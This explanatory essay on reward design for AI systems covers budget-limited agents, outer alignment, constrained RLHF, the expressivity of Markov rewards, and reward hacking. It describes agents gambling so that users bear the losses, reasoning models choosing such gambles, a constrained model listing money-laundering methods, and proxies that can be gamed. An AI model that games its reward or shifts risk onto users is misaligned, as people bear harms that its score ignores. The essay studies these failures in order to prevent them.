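Some limits affect only the agent's score, unlike the car's weak brakes, which are also a problem for its passengers. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies agents with a budget that rises and falls with their rewards. An agent stops when its budget reaches zero, so it can't lose more than it has left, much as shareholders in a limited company don't have to pay the company's debts. If the budget is b, any outcome worth less than −b counts as −b in the agent's score, but the person the agent works for may have to bear the whole loss.

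In one of their examples, an AI assistant has one more reply to give, and its budget is the user's remaining satisfaction, which stands at 10. The reply can leave the user satisfied (worth 10), neutral (1), dissatisfied (−20) or very dissatisfied (−100). The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme one:

| Reply | Possible outcomes | Expected value to the user | Expected value to the agent |
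|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the assistant gives the extreme one because its score counts losses of 100 and 20 both as 10.

The same limit can also make an agent too cautious. If many rounds remain and the budget is low, stopping early means missing the later rewards, so the agent picks safe actions even when riskier ones have a higher expected reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that when its budget is small, such an agent tends to gamble if little time remains and to play safe if much time remains. With a large enough budget, it picks the action with the highest expected reward.

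A harsher penalty doesn't stop the gambling. If the designer scored "very dissatisfied" at −1,000, the assistant would still count it as −10 and give the extreme answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend rewarding an alternative that can't lead to the same outcomes. A bonus of more than 8 for a neutral outcome would make the assistant ask for more detail. Asking rules out the worst case but lowers the user's expected value from 4.5 to 1, so the bonus makes sense only if avoiding the worst case matters more than it does in this calculation.

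In this example, a stranger repair works better. Only the moderate answer can leave the user merely dissatisfied. If the designer scored that outcome at +1 instead of −20, the moderate answer would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 to the assistant, slightly more than the extreme one. The assistant would then choose the moderate answer, and the user's expected value would rise to 7. The best reward for this assistant would therefore treat dissatisfying the user as mildly good. The same reward would be very bad for an assistant with other replies available, because it would give that assistant no reason to avoid replies that annoy people.

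Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave a version of the problem to five language models current in 2025. A player starts with $1 and has three rounds. In each round, a silver coin pays $1 for certain, and a golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game stops if the player runs out of money. A player who never has to pay debts should start with the golden coin, which gives an expected final wealth of about $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with the silver one. If the player had to pay debts, that strategy would gain only $0.25 on average, while choosing silver every time would gain $3 for certain.

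The three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose the golden coin when told to take as much time as they needed. They all chose silver when told to answer quickly, as did the two non-reasoning models. Every model chose silver over ten rounds, where starting with gold is no longer worthwhile. The researchers present this as an informal check, not statistical evidence, and the prompt asked only for the highest expected returns, without mentioning anyone who would have to pay. Still, more careful optimisation led the reasoning models to the choice that would have been worse for such a person.

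### Outer alignment at optimum

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, introduced a different test that ignores the agent's limits. According to *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, he defines a training objective as outer aligned at optimum if every model that performs optimally on it is aligned with our goals. "Aligned" here means that the model is trying to do what we want, though it may still make mistakes. If policies D and E in the recommender example had tied for the highest proxy reward, the objective would fail because of E, even if training always found D.

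A limited agent can do badly with a reward that passes the test and well with one that fails it. The delivery robot's original reward passes because a robot with unlimited planning would make the delivery, but the real robot went for the coin. The recommender's proxy reward fails because its highest-scoring policy is E, but with a cap of 6 complaints the system picks D, which is the best policy for users.

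*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* argues that many prediction tasks pass the test. A model that answers every scientific question correctly cannot use its answers to pursue other aims, because changing any answer would make that answer wrong. Prediction may fail the test when the predictions affect what happens. If people act on a model's forecasts, the model might score best with forecasts that lead them to make the world more predictable, whether or not that is good for them.

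Optimal performance is also hard to define. In chess, a program can check who won. When people label the data, optimal performance could mean giving the label they would have given. For a model trained on text from the internet, the definition must also cover prompts that nobody has ever written, so it depends on which hypothetical collection of text the model should match. A model may also do well on all the data its designers test it on and badly afterwards, so they can't easily confirm that it is optimal.

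A more basic objection is that real training never reaches the optimum, so the behaviour of perfect models may be irrelevant. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard* develops this objection by comparing a training objective to a chisel, which shapes a statue but doesn't have to look like it. Rewarding a robot for putting away rubbish strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, which may produce a robot that tidies up without caring about its score. The essay also argues that a very capable agent that did pursue its score would find errors in any scoring rule for a real-world task, so designers should avoid building such an agent instead of looking for a perfect rule. The optimal reward problem supports part of this argument, since the best reward for a limited agent doesn't have to describe what its designer wants.

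The optimum still matters if better training moves systems towards it. The coin game is a small example of how that could happen, because the reasoning models took the gamble only when they had time to work it out. An objective that passes the test at least doesn't lead systems towards a harmful optimum as they improve. How much this matters depends on whether more capable systems will pursue their training scores or keep the habits that training gave them, and neither essay has experiments that settle this.

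Even if an objective passes, a policy that scores just below the optimum may not be aligned. Suppose D scored 10 and E scored 9.9. If D counts as aligned, the objective would pass, but training that stopped slightly early could produce E. The three-premise argument avoids this problem by requiring the proxy to be accurate for every feasible policy, which is a much stronger condition.

Designers sometimes limit optimisation on purpose, but an accidental failure to optimise can help or harm people. With no cap on complaints, a recommender that missed E and chose D would lose 2 points of proxy reward and raise mean welfare from −4 to 6. With a cap of 6, a recommender that missed D and chose C would lose only 1 point of proxy reward, but mean welfare would fall from 6 to 3 and group 2 would be worse off than under current practice.

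## Safety limits and penalties in training

A designer who wants to keep a recommender away from policy E can cap the number of complaints or subtract a penalty from the proxy reward for each one. The two methods are interchangeable for some problems, but for others they lead to policies with very different effects on people.

The standard model of a capped problem is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds costs and a cap d on their expected total to the usual rewards. In terms of the visit counts F(s, a), the system looks for the policy with the highest

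Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a), subject to Σ C(s, a) × F(s, a) ≤ d

where C(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s. A problem can have several costs, each with its own cap. Visit counts are averages over everything that might happen, so this kind of cap limits the average cost. A policy that sometimes goes far over the cap still satisfies it if its cost is low enough the rest of the time.

### The price of a constraint

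The Lagrangian method solves capped problems by putting a price on the cost. In the version that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives for language models, the system maximises the average of

reward − λ × (cost − d)

The number λ, called the multiplier, is the amount of reward the system loses for each unit of cost. The method adjusts it in rounds:

1. Choose a starting value for λ, such as zero.
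2. Find the policy with the highest reward minus λ times its cost.
3. Measure that policy's cost. If it is above the cap, raise λ in proportion to the excess. If it is below the cap, lower λ in the same way, but never below zero.
4. Return to step 2 with the new λ.

In the recommender example, the cost is the number of complaints. The five policies have these scores at different prices:

| λ | A | B | C | D | E | Policy chosen |
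|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 7.3 | E |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.6 | C or E |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 | C |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −3.5 | B |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −3.0 | −7.0 | −12.5 | A |

The system picks E when the penalty per complaint is below 0.6, C when it is between 0.6 and 1, B when it is between 1 and 2, and A when it is above 2. It never picks D, which has the highest welfare. Moving from C to D adds 1 point of reward and 2 complaints, or 0.5 points per complaint. Moving from D to E adds 2 points and 3 complaints, or about 0.67 points per complaint. So any penalty low enough to make D score higher than C also makes E score higher than D.

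Suppose the cap is 6, λ starts at zero, and λ changes by 0.08 for each complaint above or below the cap. The system first picks E, which is 3 complaints over, so λ rises to 0.24. It picks E twice more, and λ reaches 0.72. The system then switches to C, which is 2 complaints under the cap, so λ falls to 0.56 and the system returns to E. From then on, it repeats a five-round cycle, picking C three times and E twice. Complaints average exactly 6 over the cycle, but λ never settles, so a designer who stopped at an arbitrary round would get either C or E.

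If the system must commit to one policy, its best option under a cap of 6 complaints is D, with a proxy reward of 8 and a mean welfare of 6. If it may choose between policies at random and the cap applies only to the average, it can raise the proxy reward to 8.2 by following C 60% of the time and E 40% of the time. Complaints still average 6, but mean welfare falls to 0.2, and Group 2's welfare averages −4.4 instead of the 5 it would have under D.

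The multiplier for this mixture is 0.6, the amount of proxy reward gained by permitting one more complaint. Raising the cap from 6 to 7 would raise the highest available reward from 8.2 to 8.8, but it would also lower mean welfare from 0.2 to −1.2 because the system would follow E more often. The multiplier helps show how much reward the operator gives up under a cap, but it doesn't measure the cap's effect on users.

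Randomising also weakens the guarantee from the three-premise argument. With a cap of 6 and no randomising, the bound on the loss was 4 and the actual loss was 0. With the same cap and proxy, randomising raises the bound to about 9.1 and the actual loss to 5.8, because the feasible set then includes mixtures that contain a lot of E, which the proxy badly overrates.

### Average, per-case and worst-case limits

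A cap on the average harm score lets a system offset rare, very bad conduct with ordinary good conduct. Suppose a chatbot gives 99 harmless responses that score −1 each, and then one that scores 90 and gets somebody killed. The average is −0.09, so the chatbot satisfies a cap of zero.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, originally wanted every response to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost during training instead and added an adjustable margin to make harmful responses less likely. The margin helps but doesn't remove the problem. If the 99 harmless responses had a cost of −2 each, the average would be −1.08, which meets the limit with a margin of 1 even though it includes the same fatal response.

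A per-case limit applies to each response separately, so a good response can't offset a bad one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts each response as safe only if its cost is zero or less. For the recommender, a per-case limit could mean at most 6 complaints every month, not 6 a month on average. The system then couldn't use E for even a single month and would pick D.

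A worst-case limit covers everything the policy might do, including very unlikely responses and responses to prompts nobody has tried. Language models give some probability to almost any text, so a model could produce a million acceptable responses and still break a worst-case limit. Testing can find violations but can't rule them out. Removing an ability, for example by giving an assistant no access to a bank account, is often more practical than training the assistant never to misuse it.

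Worst-case limits can also prevent most of the good a policy could do. A self-driving car that must not hit anyone under any conceivable conditions has to stay parked. In the three-premise argument, such a limit makes κ large because it rules out nearly all the policies that would do people any good. Worst-case limits make most sense where the possible harm is extreme and people can manage without the forbidden action.

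Researchers have also tried limits between these extremes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF replaces the average limit with a high-confidence guarantee, so training should have only a small, stated probability of producing a policy that breaks the limit. This guards against misjudging a policy from limited data, but if the limit itself is on an average, the policy can still cause rare disasters. RAD instead compares whole distributions of costs. A typical condition of this kind is that the new policy may not exceed any level of cost more often than a reference policy does. The chatbot with the fatal response would fail this test against a reference policy that never gave such responses.

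### Constraints or fixed penalties

Many developers choose a penalty at the start of training and keep it fixed. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* that this is usually a mistake when the limit is a real requirement.

Their main reason is that the right penalty may not exist. In their example, a system chooses a number x between 0 and π/2 to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, or about 0.52. A system that minimises cos x plus a penalty of c times sin x never picks π/6. If c is below 1, it picks π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. If c is above 1, it picks 0, which is far more cautious than necessary. π/6 is unreachable for the same reason as D in the recommender example.

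Even when a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take many attempts. In one example, at least half of a neural network's connections had to be switched off, and finding a satisfactory penalty took five training runs. A constrained method can solve the same problem in one run. Adjusting the multiplier during training added little work in the two cases that were timed, at 5.2% and 1.6%. A cap such as "at most 6 complaints" is also easier to discuss than a penalty such as "0.6 points per complaint", because people can understand it without knowing anything about the algorithm.

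But Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties have advantages. Penalties are easy to add to ordinary training, and moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. A penalty also makes more sense when the designer wants less of something but has no particular limit in mind. If six complaints are only slightly worse than five, a hard cap at five treats a small difference as a large one. Constrained training can also be unstable, as the recommender's cycling multiplier shows.

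A designer can also combine a cap with a penalty by penalizing only what exceeds the cap. Suppose the recommender has to commit to one policy and loses 1 point for each complaint above 6. E then scores 10 − 3 = 7, while D scores 8 and wins. Any penalty above two-thirds of a point per excess complaint gives the same result. The ordinary penalty failed because it also applied to the first 6 complaints, which the designer was willing to accept. Ramirez and colleagues exclude penalties on violations from their criticism.

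### Goals that one reward cannot express

A designer cannot always avoid caps and penalties by writing a better reward if the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three ways of stating what a system should do: listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking the sequences of events that might result. For each, they proved that some goals have no matching Markov reward.

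Suppose a security robot passes two doors each night and can lock each one or leave it open. Its owner wants exactly one door locked, so that people can escape a fire. The robot's state records which door it is at, but not what it did at the other door. Its return is therefore the sum of the points for its choice at each door.

The two acceptable policies lock only the first door or only the second. Between them, they contain the same four choices as the two unacceptable policies, which lock both doors or neither. However points are assigned, the two pairs have the same total score, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. Adding a memory of the first door to the robot's state would solve this problem.

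If the owner wanted at least one of the two doors locked, a reward could rank every acceptable policy above the unacceptable one by giving a point for each lock. But it couldn't give all three acceptable policies the same score and still rank leaving both doors open below them. For the scores to be equal, locking a second door must add nothing, whichever door was locked first, so neither lock can be worth any points. Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to show that whether a reward can express a set of acceptable policies can depend on whether those policies have to be equally good.

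Several rewards can express more goals than one can. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a reward with several components can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. For example, the robot's owner could set two limits, requiring at least one locked door and at most one. Both limits must hold every night, because a robot that tossed a coin between locking both doors and locking neither would satisfy them on average.

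*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers the goal of maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold. It proves that no single Markov reward ranks all policies the same way as this goal, unless the threshold makes no difference or the two rewards already rank policies identically. More generally, a Markov reward can replace several rewards only if the designer's goal amounts to a weighted sum of them. The theorem is related to Harsanyi's argument for adding up people's utilities, with rewards in place of utilities.

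This result is about ranking every policy. If the designer only wants one particular policy to be optimal, and that policy doesn't randomise or depend on the past, some Markov reward will make it optimal. A designer who already knew that D was best could reward the recommender for doing whatever D does. But designers usually use training to find a good policy that nobody knows yet. Skalse and Abate also point out that training on complex tasks rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward needs to rank the imperfect policies correctly too.

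### Constrained training of language models

Dai and colleagues were the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. In their 2023 experiments, raters checked each response for 14 kinds of harm and marked it safe only if they found none. The raters then compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. One model learned a reward from the helpfulness comparisons, and another learned a cost from the safety data, with positive values for harmful responses and negative values for harmless ones. Training maximised the average reward and adjusted the multiplier on the cost to control its average.

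The researchers applied this process three times to Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and after the first round they added prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. Human raters judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's, and they found the final model more helpful. Because the three rounds also brought in new data, the improvement can't all be attributed to the constraint.

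A more direct test compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Very low and very high penalties improved one quality but worsened the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier. A fixed penalty that the test skipped, such as 1.5 or 3, might have come closer.

Theory suggests that a good fixed penalty should exist. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) consider an ideal model that could give any probability to any response, trained with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. They show that if some policy meets the limits with room to spare, the right multiplier leads exactly to the constrained optimum. The KL penalty removes the kind of tie that occurred between C and E in the recommender example at a multiplier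 of 0.6. Real models can't represent every policy, so they also bound how far the result can fall short of the ideal reward and how far it can violate the limits. These bounds shrink as the model gets better at representing arbitrary policies.

The remaining difficulty is finding the multiplier. A quick method estimates it once from the starting model's responses and then trains the model. Zhang and colleagues' iterative method trains the model, measures its safety, adjusts the multiplier and trains again. They tested both on a version of Alpaca-7B, using the cost model from the first round of Safe RLHF with its sign reversed, so that higher scores meant safer responses. The constraint required the average safety score to rise by a set amount:

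| Required rise in safety | Actual rise, iterative | Actual rise, one estimate | Rise in helpfulness, iterative | Rise in helpfulness, one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.47 | 0.35 | 9.27 | 7.33 |
| 4 | 3.47 | 1.88 | 9.27 | 7.48 |
| 5 | 5.76 | 2.29 | 9.77 | 7.25 |
| 6 | 6.15 | 5.23 | 8.85 | 8.43 |
| 7 | 7.14 | 6.50 | 8.63 | 6.93 |
| 8 | 8.73 | 9.29 | 7.04 | 4.39 |
| 9 | 11.42 | 9.57 | 6.88 | 4.27 |

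On average, the iterative method reached every target except 4, and it produced more helpful models than the quick method at every target. The quick method missed all the targets from 3 to 7. But the iterative method's 95% confidence interval lies entirely above the target only for 5, 8 and 9, so its success at the other targets it reached is less certain.

Meeting a target also didn't make a model safe. The starting model's average safety score on the test questions was −6.96, and the cost model's negative scores count as harmful. A model that met the target of 3 still averaged about −3.5. Even with a target of 7, the quick method produced a model that listed nine ways to launder money for a user who asked, while the iterative model with the same target declined. The researchers measured safety with the same cost model they had used in training, which could make the results look better than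 they were, although GPT-4o mini also preferred the iterative models' responses at most targets.

Limits can also apply while a model is writing. In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues borrow Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, that people often look for options that are good enough instead of the best ones. Their method, SITAlign, maximises one quality and requires the others only to reach a threshold. At each step, it takes ten candidates for the next word or part of a word, estimates how helpful and harmless the finished response would be with each, and shifts their probabilities accordingly. It doesn't change the model, so an operator could use different thresholds for different users.

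To choose a threshold for harmlessness, the researchers sorted responses by their score from an existing reward model, on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. They set the threshold at −12 because GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses with that score or higher to be harmless. SITAlign then beat a method that maximises a weighted mix of helpfulness and harmlessness by 22.3% on helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 rated each method's responses at least as highly as the baseline model's. The weighted method did better on harmlessness.

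As expected, these figures show that a lower standard of harmlessness leaves more room for helpfulness, but they don't show that the standard was high enough. The researchers set the limit so that GPT-4 rated responses at least as harmless as the baseline's only half the time, and the baseline itself wasn't very safe. Raising the threshold made responses more harmless only up to a point, while helpfulness kept falling, which gives some support to the idea that a standard can be "good enough". Whether −12 is good enough depends on how bad the remaining harmful responses are.

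### Choosing the cost and the cap

The main objection to constraints is that a designer who can't write a reward function that captures what is good for people may be no better at writing a cost function that captures what is bad for them, or at deciding how much of that cost to allow.

The recommender example supports much of this objection. Suppose the designer replaces complaints with a direct measure of harm, the total welfare that groups lose compared with current practice. The harm is 4 for C, 12 for E, and 0 for A, B and D. If the system has to commit to one policy, it now picks D under any cap below 12, including 0. Any fixed penalty above one-sixth of a point per unit of harm also leads to D. With a good measure, the choice between caps and penalties hardly matters, and neither does the exact number. With complaints as the measure, no fixed penalty leads to D, and a cap does so only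 if it is at least 6 and below 9.

Real cost measures are much closer to the complaints than to this ideal one. On the data that Zhang and colleagues used, the cost model identified the safer of two responses 77.80% of the time. It also covers only the 14 categories of harm that the raters checked, which include violence, discrimination, financial crime and privacy violations. Flattering a user in the middle of a quarrel probably doesn't fall into any of them, so a cap on this cost would not help the friend who never gets an apology.

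Asking raters about helpfulness and safety separately has some benefits. In Dai and colleagues' study, raters agreed with one another 69.00% of the time about helpfulness and 66.53% of the time about safety, but only 61.65% of the time when they had to combine both into a single preference. The gain is modest, but more consistent data should give a more reliable reward and cost.

A cost can also be easier to specify than a reward because it doesn't have to cover everything. A designer doesn't need a theory of what makes a user's life go well to stop an assistant from spending the user's money without permission. The objection is weakest for limits like this one, on a definite action that the designer can identify and count, and strongest for limits on "harmfulness" in general, where a cost model requires nearly all the same difficult judgements as a reward model.

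### Limits that hold in use

The stated limit, which the designers specify, can differ from the effective limit, which the system can't exceed in practice, even if the designers chose the right cost and cap. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the quick method had a stated limit of 5 and produced a cost of 2.29. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a model can also satisfy a limit on its training data and break it on new cases, so the violations appear only once people are using the system.

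Other limits fail because nobody checks that they are in place. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had assumed its test agents were isolated, but that this had turned out to be false in July.

The damage from a faulty limit depends on which policies it allows. Suppose the recommender has a cap of 6 complaints and must commit to one policy, but the company logs only two out of every three complaints. E draws 9 complaints, but only 6 are logged, so it meets the cap. The system then picks E because it has the highest proxy reward, just as it would with no cap, and mean welfare drops from 6 to −4. If the company logged nine out of ten complaints, E would have 8.1 logged complaints and exceed the cap. The system would still pick D, and mean welfare would stay at 6.

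An inaccurate log can even make users better off. With a cap of 4 and two-thirds of complaints logged, D's 6 complaints appear as 4, so the system picks D instead of C and mean welfare doubles from 3 to 6. The company would be breaking its own rule without knowing it. Fixing the log without changing the cap would then make users worse off.

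## Rewards that leave something out

Constraints can remove some of the policies that a proxy reward scores wrongly, but the system still maximises that reward over the rest. Almost every reward leaves out something people care about, because some things are hard to measure and others never occur to the designer. Whether the omission does harm depends on what the system can gain by sacrificing the things left out.

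### Trading away what the reward omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that people value. People are better off whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Each attribute has a floor it can't fall below. Raising any attribute uses limited resources, so eventually one can rise only if another falls. The designer's reward depends on only some of the attributes. The system changes the world step by step to raise that reward as high as the resources allow.

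Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, so raising an attribute takes more resources the higher it already is. Going from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, and going from 7 to 8 uses 15. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, partly because community well-being is hard to measure.

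Suppose that every floor is 0 and that the recommender starts with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being. If it raises the two rewarded attributes together and lowers the other two together, it passes through these states:

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
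| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, optimizing the reward raises revenue by about seven times as much as it lowers diversity, and welfare climbs from 16 to 20, the highest level possible. After that, each further point of revenue or engagement lowers diversity or well-being by more than a point. The last step in the table adds 0.14 to the proxy reward and lowers welfare by almost 2 points, to 14.14, which is below where it began. Choosing different attributes wouldn't help. If the designers rewarded diversity and well-being instead, welfare would fall from the first step and also end at 14.14.

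Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources for something that earns reward. They point out that this state need not be bad. If the law kept diversity and well-being at 5 or above, the same reward would lead the recommender to 5 for all four attributes, which is the best feasible state. The constraint would fully compensate for the flaw in the reward, but someone would have to measure the community's well-being to enforce it.

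### When the loss has no limit

With floors of 0, welfare never drops below 14.14 in this example once the recommender has maximised its reward. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that welfare can fall to any level, however low, under any reward that rises continuously with some attributes and omits at least one. For each level, maximising the reward eventually brings welfare down to that level or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The proof assumes that, for any level of welfare, the feasible states with at least that much welfare form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.

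The squares can't illustrate this, because negative numbers have positive squares, so letting well-being fall below 0 would use up resources instead of freeing them. Suppose instead that each point below 0 frees one unit. A recommender might free resources this way by promoting posts that set users against each other, which keeps them watching advertisements. If the floors for diversity and well-being are −50, the system lowers both to −50 and has 200 units to use on revenue and engagement, which reach 10 each. The proxy reward is 20 and welfare is −80. With floors of −350, the proxy reward is 40 and welfare is −660.

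Losses grow like this because each extra point of revenue takes more resources than the last. If resource use, like welfare, were a plain sum of the attributes, each point taken from well-being would add exactly one point of revenue, and a system that wasted nothing could lower well-being forever without changing total welfare. The compactness condition fails then, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient for their result.

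The three-premise argument leads to the same warning. With floors of 0, welfare exceeds the proxy reward by the sum of diversity and well-being, which can be anything from 0 to 14.14. The best constant leaves an ε of 7.07, so the bound on the loss is 14.14, while the actual loss is 5.86. As the floors fall, ε grows without limit and the bound becomes useless. The theorem is therefore most worrying for systems that can affect things with very low floors, such as people's health. It also describes a system that fully maximizes its reward, which a weak system may never do.

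### Hackable and unhackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy is safe, and they assume nothing about attributes or resources. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable on a set of policies if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a disagreement.

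In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy reward is unhackable. It becomes hackable if the owner rewards only the attic, because the robot then gets more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much to the owner.

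Ignoring differences between the rooms can also be safe or unsafe, depending on how much each room is worth. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but the owner gives one point for each. This proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more points than cleaning the kitchen (2 rather than 1) but is worth less (2.5 rather than 3).

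An unhackable reward isn't necessarily a good one. A robot rewarded only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom has no reason to clean the kitchen, so it may leave the owner with two clean rooms instead of three. A reward that gave every policy the same score would be unhackable with respect to any true reward, but training on it would achieve nothing.

The five recommender policies can be tested in the same way, with mean welfare in place of the true reward. Policies A, B and D have proxy rewards of 3, 5 and 8 and mean welfare of 2, 5 and 6. The orders match, so the proxy is safe to maximise on these three. On all five policies it is hackable, because it ranks five of the ten possible pairs the wrong way round: C and B, and the four pairs that include E.

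Safety is much harder to achieve when the robot can randomise. Suppose the cleaning robot earns one point each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, a reward that was unhackable when it couldn't randomise. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen earns 1 point and is worth 2 to the owner. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom 60% of the time, and otherwise doing nothing, earns 1.2 points on average but is worth only 1.2, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

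Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all randomised policies, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Expected return is a weighted sum of visit counts, so each reward defines a direction in which changing those counts raises the return fastest. A system that can randomise can adjust its visit counts slightly in any direction the environment permits. If the two rewards favour different directions, some small adjustment will raise one return and lower the other, which makes the pair hackable.

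The problem remains if we consider only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward, or only policies that randomise very little. Each set still contains policies that can be adjusted slightly in any direction without leaving it.

Finite sets of policies are more promising. Skalse and colleagues argued that on a finite set, any true reward has an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does nor scores them all the same. One way to find such a proxy is to change the true reward gradually into its opposite and stop when two policies first tie. The resulting reward no longer distinguishes between those two policies, but it doesn't reverse the ranking of any pair.

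*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, every pair of policies ties at the same moment, and the resulting reward scores all the policies the same. The simplest case is a set of two policies, since two points always lie on a line. A proxy can only rank them correctly, rank them backwards or score them the same, and none of these is the result stated in the theorem.

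The correction is minor, and most sets easily meet the condition. A bigger limitation is that the theorem shows that a safe proxy exists, not that the designer's proxy is safe. Checking the designer's proxy requires knowing how the true reward ranks the policies. Another limitation is that the finite result covers systems that never randomise, whereas language models usually pick their words partly at random.

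### Is the definition too strict?

A single disagreement makes a pair of rewards hackable, even if it is tiny or training would never lead to it. If the recommender can randomise over A, B and D, an equal mixture of A and D has a proxy reward of 5.5 and a mean welfare of 4, while B scores 5 on both, so the pair is hackable. But a system that maximised the proxy would still pick D, which has the highest welfare.

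Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is "arguably too strict". Many disagreements between the proxy and the true reward involve policies that score low on the proxy and high on the true reward, which training is unlikely to find. They say an agent probably won't solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Simple policies of this kind are more of a concern, because training may find them early and then abandon them. In that case, the true reward rises at first, people come to trust the proxy, and further training then lowers the true reward.

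One suggestion is to ignore disagreements below some threshold, and another is to weight them by how likely training is to encounter the policies involved. The three-premise argument already uses something like a threshold, since its first premise allows a policy with a higher proxy reward to have lower welfare only if the difference is less than 2ε. Another definition compares the trained policy only with a trusted reference policy.

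The objection seems right that knowing a proxy is hackable does little to predict whether a particular training run will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies for nine settings and saw hacking in five. But the theorem still means that a designer can't reward a narrow task, leave out everything else people care about, and count on the omission being harmless whatever the system learns. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, and testing any policy trained on a learned reward before using it.

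### Designers who misunderstand the environment

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) starts from what a designer expects the system to do, such as reaching some states and avoiding others. The designer chooses a reward that would produce this behaviour if their beliefs about the environment were true.

In an example from Mechergui and Sreedharan, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor mistakes each switch for the other. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor therefore makes the robot press the dangerous switch. They conclude that there may be no reward that works both in the world the designer imagines and in the real one.

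The example depends on rewarding actions instead of results. In the model, the reward is for taking an action in a state, and the robot can't act after reaching either end state, so the supervisor can reward only pressing the switches. If the supervisor could reward arriving in the safe state, a robot that knew what the switches did would press the right one. Rewarding results doesn't solve every problem, because a designer won't penalise a result they believe is impossible, such as a robot climbing onto the table.

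Their proposed method uses the reward to work out what the designer expected:

1. Find the best policies for the reward in the environment as the designer imagines it.
2. List the states that all of these policies visit, which might be goals, and the states that none of them visit, which might be forbidden.
3. Look for a policy in the real environment that visits every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state.
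4. If there isn't one, ask the designer about the states that cause the conflict, update the lists and try again.

In tests on grid worlds of up to 144 squares, the method asked an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions per problem. Mechergui and Sreedharan state that it never chooses a policy that violates the designer's expectations. This guarantee assumes that the robot already knows exactly what the designer believes about the environment, and that the designer answers every question correctly. A program gave the answers in the tests. With real people, discovering their false beliefs would be a large part of the work.

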